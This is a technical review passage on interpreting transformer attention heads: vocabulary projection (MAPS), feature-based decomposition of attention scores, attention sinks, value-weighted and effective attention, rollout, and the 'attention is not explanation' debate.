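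$$\phi_R=\frac{\text{pairs whose second word is in the top } k}{\text{all pairs}}$$

For most relations $k$ is 10, or 25 for the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. If a head has the right capital in its top ten for 7 of 20 countries, its score is 35%. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%, a threshold they chose partly by comparing the heads with random matrices.

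They tested 20 relations in six models: GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two Pythia models and two Llama-3.1 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The relations cover knowledge (country to capital), language (word to antonym), translation (English to French) and simple operations on text (word to first letter). Several correspond to links in a repository. For example, "object to superclass" resembles WordNet's links from a concept to a broader one. The word pairs came from earlier datasets, websites and ChatGPT.

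To check the MAPS scores, Elhelo and Geva ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and projected each head's output onto the vocabulary. In Llama-3.1 8B, the scores for mapping a country to its capital had a correlation of 0.85 with these outputs. The correlation was 0.73 for mapping an object to its superclass, but only 0.45 for mapping a work to its location.

Second, they switched off the heads with the highest scores for a relation, up to 150 of them in most models, and compared the effect with switching off the same number of random heads. They also checked tasks that need other relations. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B, as percentages of correct answers:

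| Relation | All heads on | Relation's heads off | Random heads off | Other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89, 90 |
| Country to language | 100 | 8 | 96 | 89, 89 |
| Object to superclass | 78 | 39 | 68 | 90, 87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92, 63 |

This is much stronger evidence than a match between attention weights and a relation. The model needs the heads for capitals to name capitals, but does as well as before on the other tasks without them. Removing the heads for comparatives, however, also hurt performance on the other tasks. The random heads could come from any layer, while the relation heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers, so random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison. The losses were often smaller in the Llama models, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in the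 comparison conditions.

MAPS also shows that a head can suppress a relation. Of the heads that implement at least one relation, between 20% and 36% suppress at least one. Such a head might attend to "France" and lower the logit of "Paris". Someone who based a post-hoc explanation on the attention weight would probably conclude, wrongly, that attention to "France" helped the model answer "Paris".

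For heads with no known relation, Elhelo and Geva collected the 30 tokens that each head changes most and the five tokens it promotes most for each of those tokens. They asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern, and it described one for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One pattern mapped a period of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". In 80% of the cases they checked, human judges agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern.

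MAPS is limited to relations between single tokens, which is a serious restriction in medicine, where few names are that short. Its scores carry over to longer names to some extent. When the first word of each pair had several tokens, the scores' correlation with the heads' outputs was about the same or higher in 53 of 64 comparisons. MAPS also leaves out the heads' bias terms and works less well in early layers. Its main limitation is that it examines only the output-value part, so it can show that a head would promote "Paris" if it attended to "France", but not when the head attends to "France".

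### Heads that answer only part of a question

Even when researchers know where a head attends and what it promotes, it may explain only part of the model's answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how the model Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They divided each head's effect on the logits according to the token it attended to, as in the formula for $c_{ij}(t)$ above. This separated three kinds of heads:

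- **Subject heads** attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, such as "Italy" or "Rome".
- **Relation heads** attend to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject is.
- **Mixed heads** attend to both and combine the two effects.

To count as a subject or relation head, a head had to get at least ten times as much of its average effect on the correct answer from one part of the prompt as from the other. The right answer emerges because the separate effects add up. With invented numbers:

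| | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Relation head | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Total | +4 | +2 | +2 |

Suppose a post-hoc method reports that the model answered "Italy" because a head attended to the concept "country". The concept is correct, and the head did raise the logit of "Italy", but it raised the logit of "Spain" just as much. The head therefore explains why the model named a country, but not why it chose Italy. Chughtai and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a component's activity with its activity on another prompt, to confirm that the relation heads hardly depend on the subject. Patching the top relation heads did not reduce performance on average. In their preliminary results, the heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

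Subject heads can also promote attributes of the subject regardless of the question. One promotes "basketball" in response to "Michael Jordan is from the country of", so attention to "Michael Jordan" does not mean the model is retrieving his nationality.

Ni and colleagues found a division of labour between heads that makes matching with triples harder still. Their test, GAR, uses short puzzles such as "John has an apple. Mary has a dog. So Mary has a kind of", where the answer is "animal". In Vicuna-33B they describe two types of heads that follow relations:

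- **Relating heads** attend from one member of a pair to the other, for instance from "fruit" to "apple". The relation is in the query-key part, so a comparison of attention weights with triples could find it.
- **Predicting heads** attend from the end of the prompt to a word such as "car" and raise the logit of "vehicle". The relation is in the output-value part. The attention pattern links "car" to the last word of the prompt, often "of", and no repository contains that pair.

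The predicting heads differed between relations. One head supplied the country a city is in, another what a thing is used for, and three others what kind of thing something is. Ni and colleagues identified these heads with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. They then forced several other types of heads to attend to the expected word, which made the model considerably more accurate. They left the predicting heads out of this test because those heads vary with the relation, so the evidence for the most concept-specific heads is a gradient estimate rather than a direct intervention. The relations come from hand-made lists, although "kind of" and "used for" have close counterparts in WordNet and ConceptNet.

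### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Vocabulary projection helps explain what a head adds to the output. To explain why the head attended to a particular token, researchers can split the attention score, the number that softmax turns into a weight, into parts. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each of the model's vectors as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as names of symptoms. A feature's activation is a number that measures how strongly the feature is present.

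Since a score is a dot product of a query and a key, and each of these comes from a sum of features, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of features:

$$s_{ij}=\sum_a\sum_b z_a\,z_b\,\frac{(W_Q f_a)\cdot(W_K f_b)}{\sqrt d}+\text{other terms}$$

Here $f_a$ is a feature of the attending token with activation $z_a$, and $f_b$ is a feature of the attended token with activation $z_b$. The other terms cover biases and what the autoencoder did not capture. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed this into a practical method at Anthropic in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives essentially the same equation and points out that the fraction depends only on the model's parameters, so researchers can calculate it without running the model on any text.

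In the earlier example, "headache" had a score of 2 for "Aspirin". Suppose each word has two active features and the other terms are zero:

| Feature of "headache" | Feature of "Aspirin" | Product of activations | Interaction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| symptom | painkiller | 2.0 × 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| symptom | first word of sentence | 2.0 × 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| noun | painkiller | 1.0 × 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
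| noun | first word of sentence | 1.0 × 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Under a concept-linked explanation, the head attends from a symptom to a painkiller. That pair contributes 0.6 to the score, while the noun–first word pair, which has nothing to do with medicine, contributes 1.2. If the scores for the other two words stayed the same, removing the symptom–painkiller term would lower the attention weight on "Aspirin" from 0.67 to 0.52, and removing the noun–first word term instead would lower it to 0.37. The attention weight alone does not show how much each pair contributes.

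Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model answers "grand" (big). They found a limited set of heads that carry information from "small" features to "large" features. These heads attend to "petit" partly because of "opposite" features at the attending position and "adjective" features at the attended one. Suppressing the "opposite" features made the model much less likely to answer "grand", and it began giving synonyms of "petit" instead. These findings come close to a full account of antonymy, a relation that WordNet also records, because they cover both why the heads attend and what they add.

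Strong attention can also mean that a relation does not hold. In one example, a model had to say whether the color of a banana is yellow and, in a separate version, whether it is red. One set of heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and another set did so when they did not. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads' queries, the attention shifted from the first set to the second and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Someone searching for heads that link things to their properties would find the first set but might dismiss the second as noise because it links bananas to red.

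Ni and colleagues had found similar heads in Vicuna-33B, two that respond to true statements and two that respond to false ones. A small classifier given only the attention strength of these four heads separated true from false statements in another dataset with 86% accuracy. When the researchers forced the wrong pair of heads to respond and switched off the right pair, the model changed 131 of 330 correct answers.

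Splitting a token's score explains that score, but an attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can list the contributions at every position, but they cannot yet automatically identify the ones that kept attention away from the other tokens. In one experiment, they had to intervene on between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, and they suspect this was because later heads compensate for the ones they changed. Their evidence consists of a few prompts they chose to study.

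### Reading both parts of a head together

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that applies feature analysis to both parts of a head. In one example, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The attention score comes mainly from a feature for the vowel sound in "gleam" and a feature for a line break after the same sound. The output-value part then copies the line break by raising its logit. The rhyme therefore affects only where the head attends, and an explanation based on the meanings of "gleam" and "dream" would be wrong.

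Luger and colleagues also studied a head that attends mostly between places. To test whether it links countries to their cities, a relation in Wikidata, they used 185 sentences that each list five cities and say that all are in the same country, although one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. Random guessing would pick out the foreign city 20% of the time.

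The head's parameters help explain this. In the model's running representation, the vectors of a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17 (1 means the same direction, −1 the opposite). After the head converts them into queries and keys, the average is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is close to zero. The head encodes which cities belong to which country, but uses this information to attend less to a country's own cities. An enrichment ratio for country–city triples would be low, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the head ignores the relation.

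Linking concepts to words can miss what a head responds to. In another text, the same head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. No concept linker would assign "a" to a country, but the text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to the position of "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they used other African countries instead, the median weight was 0.27, so the head responded to the mismatch between the named country and Zambia, though usually less strongly than in the original text.

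Luger and colleagues caution that they only partly understand this head, since many of the texts it responds to do not fit the description. They also show how a few cases can mislead. Another head joins the two tokens into which the model splits years such as 1776. Judging by the features, it seemed to do this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tested each year, it responded strongly only for years up to 1986.

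Other researchers have also linked what a head attends to with what it adds to the output. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) looks for features in GPT-2 small that both attract a head's attention and shape its output, but notes that the features doing each may differ. For example, a head might attend to "Aspirin" because it is the first word, then pass on the information that it is a painkiller. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) traces both attention and output for the step from "large" to "small", but in a model trained further to make its attention sparse, so the result is not a post-hoc explanation of the original model.

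*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for small sets of directions along which queries and keys match, without using an autoencoder. It finds some that correspond to semantic categories in large language models and can then attribute attention scores to these categories.

### Giving features repository labels

The features in these studies have descriptions such as "name of an aunt or uncle", which do not come from a repository. d'Aquin and Klochko (2025), in *Using Knowledge Graphs to Measure and Characterize the Interpretability of Deep Learning Interpretations*, propose a way to label features with a knowledge graph. Each input must correspond to an entity in the graph. The method has three steps:

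1. Find the 20 inputs that activate a feature most and the 20 that activate it least.
2. Collect the properties of these 40 entities from the graph, including properties of the entities they link to.
3. Train a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the properties, to separate the two groups.

The tree approximately defines the feature, and its accuracy measures how well the graph describes that feature. In one example, d'Aquin and Klochko trained the language model DistilBERT to predict from painters' biographies whether major museums exhibit their work. For the graph, they used DBpedia, which draws its facts from Wikipedia. One unit, obtained by grouping similar activity in the model, mainly identified socialist realist painters, and its tree was 92.5% accurate. A tree for another unit, which separated Italian from Spanish painters, was 95% accurate.

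These figures probably overstate how well the labels fit, because d'Aquin and Klochko do not describe testing the trees on new inputs. Luck alone can produce a good score, as it can when searching for the best of many heads. Among 200 properties that are true or false at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one separates the 40 examples with 70% accuracy or better. Trees that combine several properties can score even higher.

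The paper's main experiment used a model that predicts the energy of materials from their atomic structure, not a language model. In each layer, it compared the 16 best single-question trees for each kind of unit. Features from sparse autoencoders averaged between 78% and 84% accuracy, and the model's original units between 74% and 81%. The autoencoders provided three times as many units to choose from, which may account for some of this fairly small difference.

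A combined method could label features this way and then use them to split attention scores. For example, it could attribute 0.6 of a score of 2 to a symptom feature and a painkiller feature, each tied to a UMLS entry. Because it would attach concepts to what the model represents at a position rather than to the word there, it could also handle cases like the "a" that carried information about Zambia.

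*HeadVis* comes closest to this among the published methods, but it has no link to a repository. Work on the features themselves is moving towards such a link. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds knowledge graphs from features, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) examines whether features are organised from broad to narrow, as WordNet's concepts are. If they are not, a feature may have no single matching entry, and the analyst would again have to choose between "aspirin", "analgesic" and "drug".

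## What the attention weight leaves out

A token's contribution to a head's output depends on both its attention weight and the vector that the weight multiplies. The weight also doesn't show how earlier layers moved information between tokens. The concept with the largest attention weight may therefore not have contributed the most.

### The length of the value vector

Suppose a head has these weights when it computes its output for the last word of "Aspirin treats headache". The lengths are invented.

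| Attended word | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 8% |
| treats | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 13% |
| headache | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 79% |

The head gives the drug the largest attention weight, but the symptom contributes the most to the head's output and the drug contributes the least.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed using this product in place of the weight. The result is value-weighted attention:

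$$n_{ij}=A_{ij}\,\lVert W_O W_V\,x_j\rVert$$

The double bars stand for the length of the value vector after conversion by $W_O$. In BERT, the standard deviation of these lengths was 22% of their mean in an average head. In the most variable head, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so one token could contribute about 13 times as much as another with the same weight.

Common words had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight. The names of drugs and diseases are mostly rare words, so value-weighting will tend to raise their share even in heads unrelated to medicine. A fair baseline for concept matching would therefore compare them with other words of similar frequency.

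When a concept's name has several words, such as "acute heart failure", the attention weights add up, but the vectors can cancel. If two words contribute vectors of length 0.3 in opposite directions, the lengths add up to 0.6 although the vectors sum to zero. An analyst should add the vectors before measuring the length, as Kobayashi and colleagues do when they combine heads. Even then, the length does not show which logits the vector raises or lowers.

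### Attention sinks

Softmax makes each token's weights add up to 1 even when a head has nothing useful to add at that position. Clark and colleagues suspected that BERT's heads put unneeded weight on separator tokens. Separators could collect little information from the text for other tokens to pick up, because more than 90% of the attention from separators went to separators. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the weight on separators also barely affected the model's output.

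Kobayashi and colleagues found that a large attention weight can have little effect when the vector it multiplies is short. For separators, weight and vector length had a correlation of −0.69, so heads that gave separators more weight tended to give them shorter vectors. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06.

The same thing happens in models that generate text, usually at the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while looking for a way to process very long texts. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On a book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it could attend to the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the improvement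 depended on their position and hardly at all on their meaning.

In the running example, "Aspirin" is the first word of the sentence. If the model adds no start token, the word may receive its weight of 0.67 only because it comes first. Putting a few neutral words in front of the sentence would be an easy test.

Sinks are also very common. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token's average weight exceeded 0.3. In Llama-3 8B, 99% of heads met this criterion on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The first token's key vector points in a similar direction to most queries, so it attracts a large weight, but its value vector is short.

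#### Why models have them

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep deep models from blending their tokens too much. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a text for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors without the start token. They also describe a head that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. Because the start token has the shortest value vector, a large weight on it means the head is effectively off. In a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention went to the start token.

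Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax models need an attention sink to solve some tasks. In the task studied, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Suppose a one-layer model gave ordinary tokens substantial weight at the other positions. To output zero there, it would have to shrink their value vectors to almost nothing, and then it could not output their average at the trigger. It must therefore put nearly all the weight on the start token at those positions. Deeper models must have a sink in at least one layer. Attention whose weights need not add up to 1 can solve the task without a sink.

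Some sinks do pass on information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, studied transformers that process images and found two kinds of sink that look the same in an attention pattern. One kind had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these to zero changed little. The other had value vectors of ordinary length, which added much the same information at many positions, and removing that contribution changed the model's representations. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) similarly warns against simply leaving out BERT's special tokens, because BERT's opening token may hold some of the sentence's grammatical information.

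#### How a sink distorts a concept's share

Suppose the same head processes two clinical notes that each mention a disease:

| | Weight on the sink | Weight on the disease | Disease share without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Note B | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

With the original weights, the disease gets twice as much attention in note B as in note A. If the analyst removes the sink and rescales the other weights, as in the earlier separator example, the disease gets twice as much in note A. If the sink's value vector is close to zero and all the others have length 1, the disease contributes 0.12 in note A and 0.24 in note B, so the rescaled weights reverse the true order. They show how the head divides its attention among tokens other than the sink, and they make a head with almost no output appear to attend strongly to the disease. Value-weighting avoids this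 because it reduces the sink's figure without raising the others.

The analyst also has to find the sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2-7B it appears around the second layer, together with a sudden increase in the length of the first token's vector. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that sinks can move or vanish between steps in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps, so leaving out one fixed position would not work for these models.

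#### Models with weaker sinks

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies and lists several designs that reduce sinks, including gates, changes to softmax and learned biases. A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token, which gives the head another way to switch off. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that gates lowered the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and also improved the models' performance.

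Attention patterns in a gated model look cleaner but are not necessarily easier to interpret. A head can give a disease a weight of 0.6 while the head's gate is almost closed, so the disease contributes almost nothing. In an ungated model, the large weight on the sink would at least have been a sign that the head was off. Value-weighted attention for a gated model therefore has to include the gate. Fesser and colleagues also found that gates in image models removed the idle sinks but increased the number of sinks that pass on information.

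### Different weights with the same output

Suppose an attention head gives weights of 0.6 to "aspirin", 0.1 to "ibuprofen" and 0.3 to "headache" in a text, and the two drugs have identical value vectors in that head. Swapping the two drugs' weights would not change the head's output, but a concept-linked explanation would report attention to aspirin in one case and to ibuprofen in the other.

The value vectors do not have to be identical. If the third token's vector is the average of the first two, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give the same output as weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that long texts always allow such changes. For a text of $n$ tokens and value vectors with $d_v$ entries, alternatives generally exist when

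$$n > d_v + 1$$

Among more than $d_v$ vectors of length $d_v$, at least one must be a combination of the others, so different weights can give the same sum. The condition has an extra 1 because the new weights must add up to 1. They must also stay positive, which limits how much they can change when nearly all the weight is on one token. In BERT $d_v$ is 64, so the condition holds from 66 tokens upwards. Qiu and colleagues used heads with 128 entries and texts of 4,096 tokens, so the last token's weights can vary in at least 3,967 independent directions without changing the sum. The example of the two drugs shows that shorter texts can also have alternative weights.

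(Here "length" in "vectors of length $d_v$" means the number of entries, not the size that value-weighting measures.)

The model's own weights remain unambiguous despite the proof, because the query-key part still computes only one set. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) uses a stricter definition, which counts alternative weights only if the head's query-key computation could produce them. Experiments that replace attention distributions in trained models raise a related question about the final answer. If aspirin and ibuprofen have the same value vector, the head passes on nothing specific to aspirin. The concept label "aspirin" may then correctly describe where the head attended, but "painkiller" better describes what it contributed.

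Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that cannot affect the head's output. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the tokens' converted value vectors, and let $N(T)$ be the set of all weight changes that $T$ turns into zero. Then

$$A^{\perp}=A-\text{projection of } A \text{ onto } N(T)$$

In the example, moving weight from one drug to the other has no effect, so $N(T)$ contains the direction (1, −1, 0). The projection of (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) onto this direction is (0.25, −0.25, 0), and subtracting it gives effective weights of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. The swapped weights give the same result, so the two computations now receive the same label.

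Effective weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so calling them shares is awkward. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose rows still add up to 1. Effective attention also ignores vector length unless a vector is exactly zero or a combination of others. In this section's first table, for example, "Aspirin" keeps its effective weight of 0.6 if the three value vectors point in independent directions, even though it contributes only 8% of the total.

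### Mixing across layers

Each head reads vectors from the layer below, and those vectors already combine several words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector in BERT. The median contribution of the original token at a position fell from 30.6% after the first layer to 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed the most at 30% of positions.

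A simple linear map could still recover 93% of the original words from the last layer's vectors. The vector at "treats" can therefore identify that word and also hold information about aspirin, and the attention weight does not show which of these a head uses.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a way to trace attention back to the input, called attention rollout. It first averages the weights over the heads in each layer. It then allows for the residual connection, through which each position keeps its existing vector and adds the attention output to it. If $A_l$ is the averaged pattern in layer $l$ and $I$ is the pattern in which every token attends only to itself, then

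$$\bar A_l=0.5\,A_l+0.5\,I,\qquad R_l=\bar A_l\,R_{l-1},\qquad R_0=I$$

Here is a two-layer example, with weights rounded to one decimal place. Each set of three numbers gives the weights on "Aspirin", "treats" and "headache", in that order.

| Layer | Attending word | Attention weights | With the residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aspirin | 0.8, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.90, 0.10, 0.00 |
| 1 | treats | 1.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 |
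| 1 | headache | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |
| 2 | headache | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |

To find how much of "Aspirin" reaches "headache" after two layers, multiply the weights along each route and add the results:

$$0.05\times0.90+0.40\times0.50+0.55\times0.10=0.30$$

The same calculation gives 0.26 for "treats" and 0.44 for "headache". In layer 2, the attention weight from "headache" to "treats" is eight times the weight from "headache" to "Aspirin". After rollout, "Aspirin" has slightly more weight than "treats", because the position of "treats" had taken in so much from "Aspirin".

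Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and the method computes the most that could travel from each input word. In the example, all three words get 0.55, so flow does not separate them. This is consistent with Abnar and Zuidema's finding that flow spreads its values over a group of important words.

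Rollout makes strong assumptions. It counts the residual connection as exactly half of every vector, ignores the lengths and directions of value vectors, and leaves out the feed-forward networks. All its numbers are positive, so contributions cannot cancel each other. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as an approximation rather than an account of how the model's vectors change.

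Sinks make rollout's results worse in models that generate text. Suppose every token gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token in each layer. Accounting for the residual connection halves this to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 on other tokens after one layer but only $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%, after ten. Rollout would then attribute almost everything to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema warn that even without sinks, the mask on later tokens biases rollout towards early ones, and recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

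### Measured effects on the labels

Nobody appears to have matched attention to a knowledge repository both with and without these corrections. The closest test is word alignment, in which each word of a translation is paired with its source word. As in concept matching, the label comes from the attention pattern, but here people have recorded the right answers. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models and paired each word with the source word that had the highest weight. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with value-weighting, averaged over five training runs. A harder version, which used the word the model was about to produce, had error rates of 47.7% and 41.4%. Most of the errors remained, but value-weighting reduced them, partly by discounting the end-of-sentence marker, which had received large attention weights.

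*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) compared ordinary and effective attention in BERT models trained further on five language tasks. On the task of judging whether one text follows from another, patterns in which most tokens attend to the same few positions made up 27.9% of ordinary attention patterns and 11.5% of effective ones. In one example, ordinary attention highlighted the separator, while effective attention highlighted every mention of "antibiotics". A concept linker would find no concept for the separator but would link "antibiotics" to a class of drugs, though this example covers only one head on one text.

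The corrections sometimes give different results. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's opening token contributes little, but Sun and Marasović found that effective attention gives it about as much weight as uncorrected attention does. This may be because effective attention keeps the full weight of a short vector when no combination of other vectors can replace it. The models also differed, in that only Sun and Marasović's used the opening token to produce their answers.

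The evidence for rollout depends heavily on the model. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then replaced one word at a time to see how much each mattered. The last layer's attention weights had a correlation of 0.29 with these effects, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But the first layer's weights reached 0.69 without any correction. When they compared the methods with gradients in a model that judges film reviews, the correlations were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

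*AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to models that generate text and tested whether it could find the part of a passage that answers a question. Rollout's average precision was 23.1%, compared with 73.7% for the paper's own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. Rollout does not use the model's output probabilities, so it does not show whether the words it highlights made the answer more or less likely.

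## The dispute over attention as explanation

Value-weighting and rollout assume that some version of the attention weights can explain a model's output, which researchers began to debate in 2019. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) concluded that standard attention weights do not meaningfully explain predictions. A few months later, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replied that Jain and Wallace's experiments did not establish this.

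Critics argue that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered, very different weights should lead to a different prediction, and removing the most attended words should change the model's decision. In experiments, attention weights often failed all three tests, but researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to pass them.

### The models in the early experiments

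Most of the early experiments used recurrent networks, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates an internal state at each step. The usual version, a BiLSTM, reads in both directions and produces a vector for each word that also depends on the surrounding words. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer turns the average into a prediction. For a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, the predicted probability is

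$$\hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t\Big)=\sigma\Big(\sum_t\alpha_t s_t\Big),\qquad s_t=\theta\cdot h_t$$

where $h_t$ is the vector for word $t$, $\alpha_t$ is its attention weight, $\theta$ holds the output layer's parameters, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Each word has a score $s_t$, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the scores.

A BiLSTM's recurrent layers combine information from different words before attention weights the results, whereas a transformer uses attention to combine that information.

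### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient estimates how much the prediction would change if a word's input changed slightly while the attention weights stayed fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and runs the model again to see how much the prediction changes. The comparison covered text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

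To compare two measures, they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that both measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 therefore means that, without ties, the measures agree on 70% of pairs. Random rankings would agree on 50%, for a τ of 0. These are some of the averages, with a range where the two classes differed:

| Task | BiLSTM attention and gradients | BiLSTM attention and leave-one-out | Averaging model, attention and gradients |
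|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A BiLSTM can spread the information in the word "waste" over the vectors of neighbouring words, and the attention weight on "waste" then no longer measures what that word contributed. The averaging model has no recurrent part, so each word's vector depends only on that word. Its attention weights agree with the gradients much better than the BiLSTM's do, which suggests that this mixing causes much of the disagreement.

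Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Long texts contain many irrelevant words, whose order in any ranking is close to random, and this noise could lower attention's agreement with the other two measures. But Jain and Wallace point out that it should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. They concede that attention might still agree with the other measures about the few most important words.

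A more basic objection is that no measure of importance is known to be correct. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a review of the dispute, describes how Neely and colleagues compared attention with five established explanation methods. The methods agreed only slightly with one another, and Neely and colleagues concluded that agreement should not be a criterion for judging explanations. This is a good reason not to treat gradients as the truth, but it does little to support attention as an explanation. Leave-one-out measures how the output changes when a word is removed, so an attention weight that fails to predict this change is a poor guide to the word's effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the case against attention convincing.

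### Alternative weights that leave the prediction unchanged

The second expectation caused most of the disagreement. Jain and Wallace first shuffled the attention weights of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. They found many texts in which one word had a large weight but shuffling changed the prediction little. In a negative film review containing the phrase "what a waste of time", the model gave "waste" a high weight and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The median change after shuffling was 0.006.

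They then searched for the most different weights that would keep the prediction almost the same. The prediction could move by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. To measure how far the new weights $\beta$ were from the original weights $\alpha$, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\beta)=\frac12\sum_t\alpha_t\ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t}+\frac12\sum_t\beta_t\ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t},\qquad m_t=\frac{\alpha_t+\beta_t}{2}$$

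The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they favour entirely different words. Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights came close to this maximum for many texts. In one film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either one is misleading.

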